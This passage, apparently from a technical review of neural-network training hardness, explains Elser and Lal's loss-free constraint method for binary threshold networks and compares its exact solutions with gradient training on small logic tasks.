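| Fitting a small network takes exponential time, or close to brute-force time | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Lost its support |

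Blum and Rivest's proof starts from Set-Splitting and doesn't use the hypothesis. A translation like theirs, combined with the hypothesis, would imply that the time to fit three units grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but that stronger claim no longer follows. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier used the hypothesis in 2021 to argue that brute-force search is essentially the best way to fit a two-layer ReLU network as the number of inputs grows, and their conclusion no longer follows either.

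A bound may still be true after it has lost its support, and losing that support doesn't provide a faster training method. It also doesn't affect the explanation of failed runs on small tasks, because at those sizes exponential and slightly faster growth hardly differ.

### Training without a loss

If the solution exists and the problem isn't hard for every algorithm, it makes sense to try something other than gradient descent. *Learning Without Loss* (Elser, 2019) replaced the loss with a set of exact conditions that the network has to satisfy. In 2026, Elser and Lal developed this approach for networks of threshold units whose inputs and outputs are all +1 or −1. Their results on random logic circuits appear at the start.

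Their method gives each unit its own copy of its inputs, weights and output for every training example. It then tries to satisfy two sets of conditions:

- **A:** in every copy, the output is the sign of the weighted sum, and the sum is not too close to zero.
- **B:** the copies agree with one another. Each unit's output equals the corresponding input of the next unit, and a weight has the same value for every example.

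Either set alone is easy to satisfy with a *projection*, which moves the numbers to the nearest point that satisfies that set. The difficulty is finding a point that satisfies both. The obvious method alternates between the two projections, but it can get stuck.

For example, suppose A contains the points 0 and 10 on a number line and B contains 2 and 10, so the only solution is 10, the point they share. Starting from 0, the alternating method moves to 2, the nearest point in B, then back to 0, the nearest point in A, and repeats these two steps forever.

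Elser and Lal use a different update. From the current position z, they find the nearest point a in A, reflect z through it to get 2a − z, and find the point b in B nearest to that reflection. The new position is

z + β × (b − a)

where β is a step size. With β = 1, the search goes as follows:

| z | a | 2a − z | b | b − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
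| 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 0 |

The mismatch between a and b keeps moving z until a different point of A is closer. The search stops at a solution when a and b are equal. In a real network, the distance between them, called the gap, may rise as well as fall during the search. Elser and Lal have no proof that the search always succeeds, and they point out that a guarantee that methods like this finish in polynomial time would make NP-complete problems easy.

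The rule that sums must stay away from zero also keeps the units simple. A unit has m inputs, and its squared weights add up to m. If k inputs have equal weights and the rest have weight zero, each nonzero weight has size √(m/k). When k is odd, this is also the smallest size the unit's sum can have. Requiring every sum to have size at least √(m/3) therefore means that such a unit can use at most three inputs. It can then copy an input or compute a simple AND, OR or majority, with any of its inputs reversed.

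### Exact solutions and the comparison with gradient training

The method found exact solutions to several small problems:

| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers | Two hidden layers of 4 units | Exact on all 16 products |
| Multiply two 3-bit numbers | Three hidden layers of 12 units | Exact on all 64 products after about 500,000 iterations |
| Compress 32 random strings to 5 bits and restore them | A 5-unit code layer and one more hidden layer of 32 units | Exact on all 32 strings |

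The first of these networks has little spare capacity, since the gap never closed when Elser and Lal reduced either hidden layer to three units. The solution works as a circuit of nine gates, and an exhaustive search showed that the smallest possible circuit has eight, so training came within one gate of a minimal solution. Elser and Lal don't report how often training this network succeeded.

They do give one for the part of the compression network that restores 32 strings from their codes. When they allowed about five relevant inputs per unit, all 20 runs succeeded (the Wilson interval for the success rate is 84% to 100%). When they raised the limit to seven, no run succeeded within two million iterations, even though every solution to the stricter problem also solves the looser one.

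Elser and Lal estimate that fully specifying one of the random circuits takes at least 132 or 176 examples, depending on the type of gate, so the constraint method's 256 examples are close to the fewest that could be enough. The method took similar numbers of iterations from three different starting points, whereas gradient training of minimal networks depends heavily on the starting point, a difference Elser and Lal can't explain.

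To test whether the improvement came from the search method or from the simple, gate-like units, Elser and Lal gave gradient training some of the same features. The table shows the share of output bits that these networks got right on new strings from the majority-gate circuit, as the number of training examples rose from 128 to 512.

| Gradient-trained network | Correct bits |
|---|---|
| Hidden units output only +1 or −1 | 69% to 85% |
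| Tanh units | 73% to 79% |
| All weights in a layer have the same size | 67% to 71% |
| Outputs of +1 or −1 and weights of the same size | 66% to 68% |

None of them came close to the constraint method, so binary values alone don't explain its success. Smaller batches made no real difference to ordinary gradient training. But the networks in the table could still use all their inputs, and each result comes from one seed and one fixed training budget.

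Limiting the number of inputs per unit had mixed effects. Elser and Lal tested such limits on Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The constraint method seemed to need 96 examples to learn one step. Gradient training with a penalty that favours few inputs per unit also learned the rule perfectly, from 160 examples. When they instead cut each unit to three inputs after every gradient step, the network couldn't fit even its training examples. For two steps of the rule, gradient training had difficulty fitting the training data even with the penalty.

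These results suggest that the search method matters as well as the type of unit, and that gradient descent misses some solutions that another practical algorithm can find. Elser and Lal didn't test the constraint method on the Game of Life, ten-digit addition or parities of many bits, so it's unknown whether it would find the solutions discussed earlier.

Later in 2026, Elser and Lal's *Machine-learnable Sets* used the same method to train networks to compress strings and reproduce them exactly. This worked for mirror-symmetric patterns, even when some of the mirrored halves had reversed contrast, but the networks reproduced strings from a random circuit only approximately. That failure is harder to interpret because no known network can turn those strings back into their codes, so there may have been no solution for training to find.
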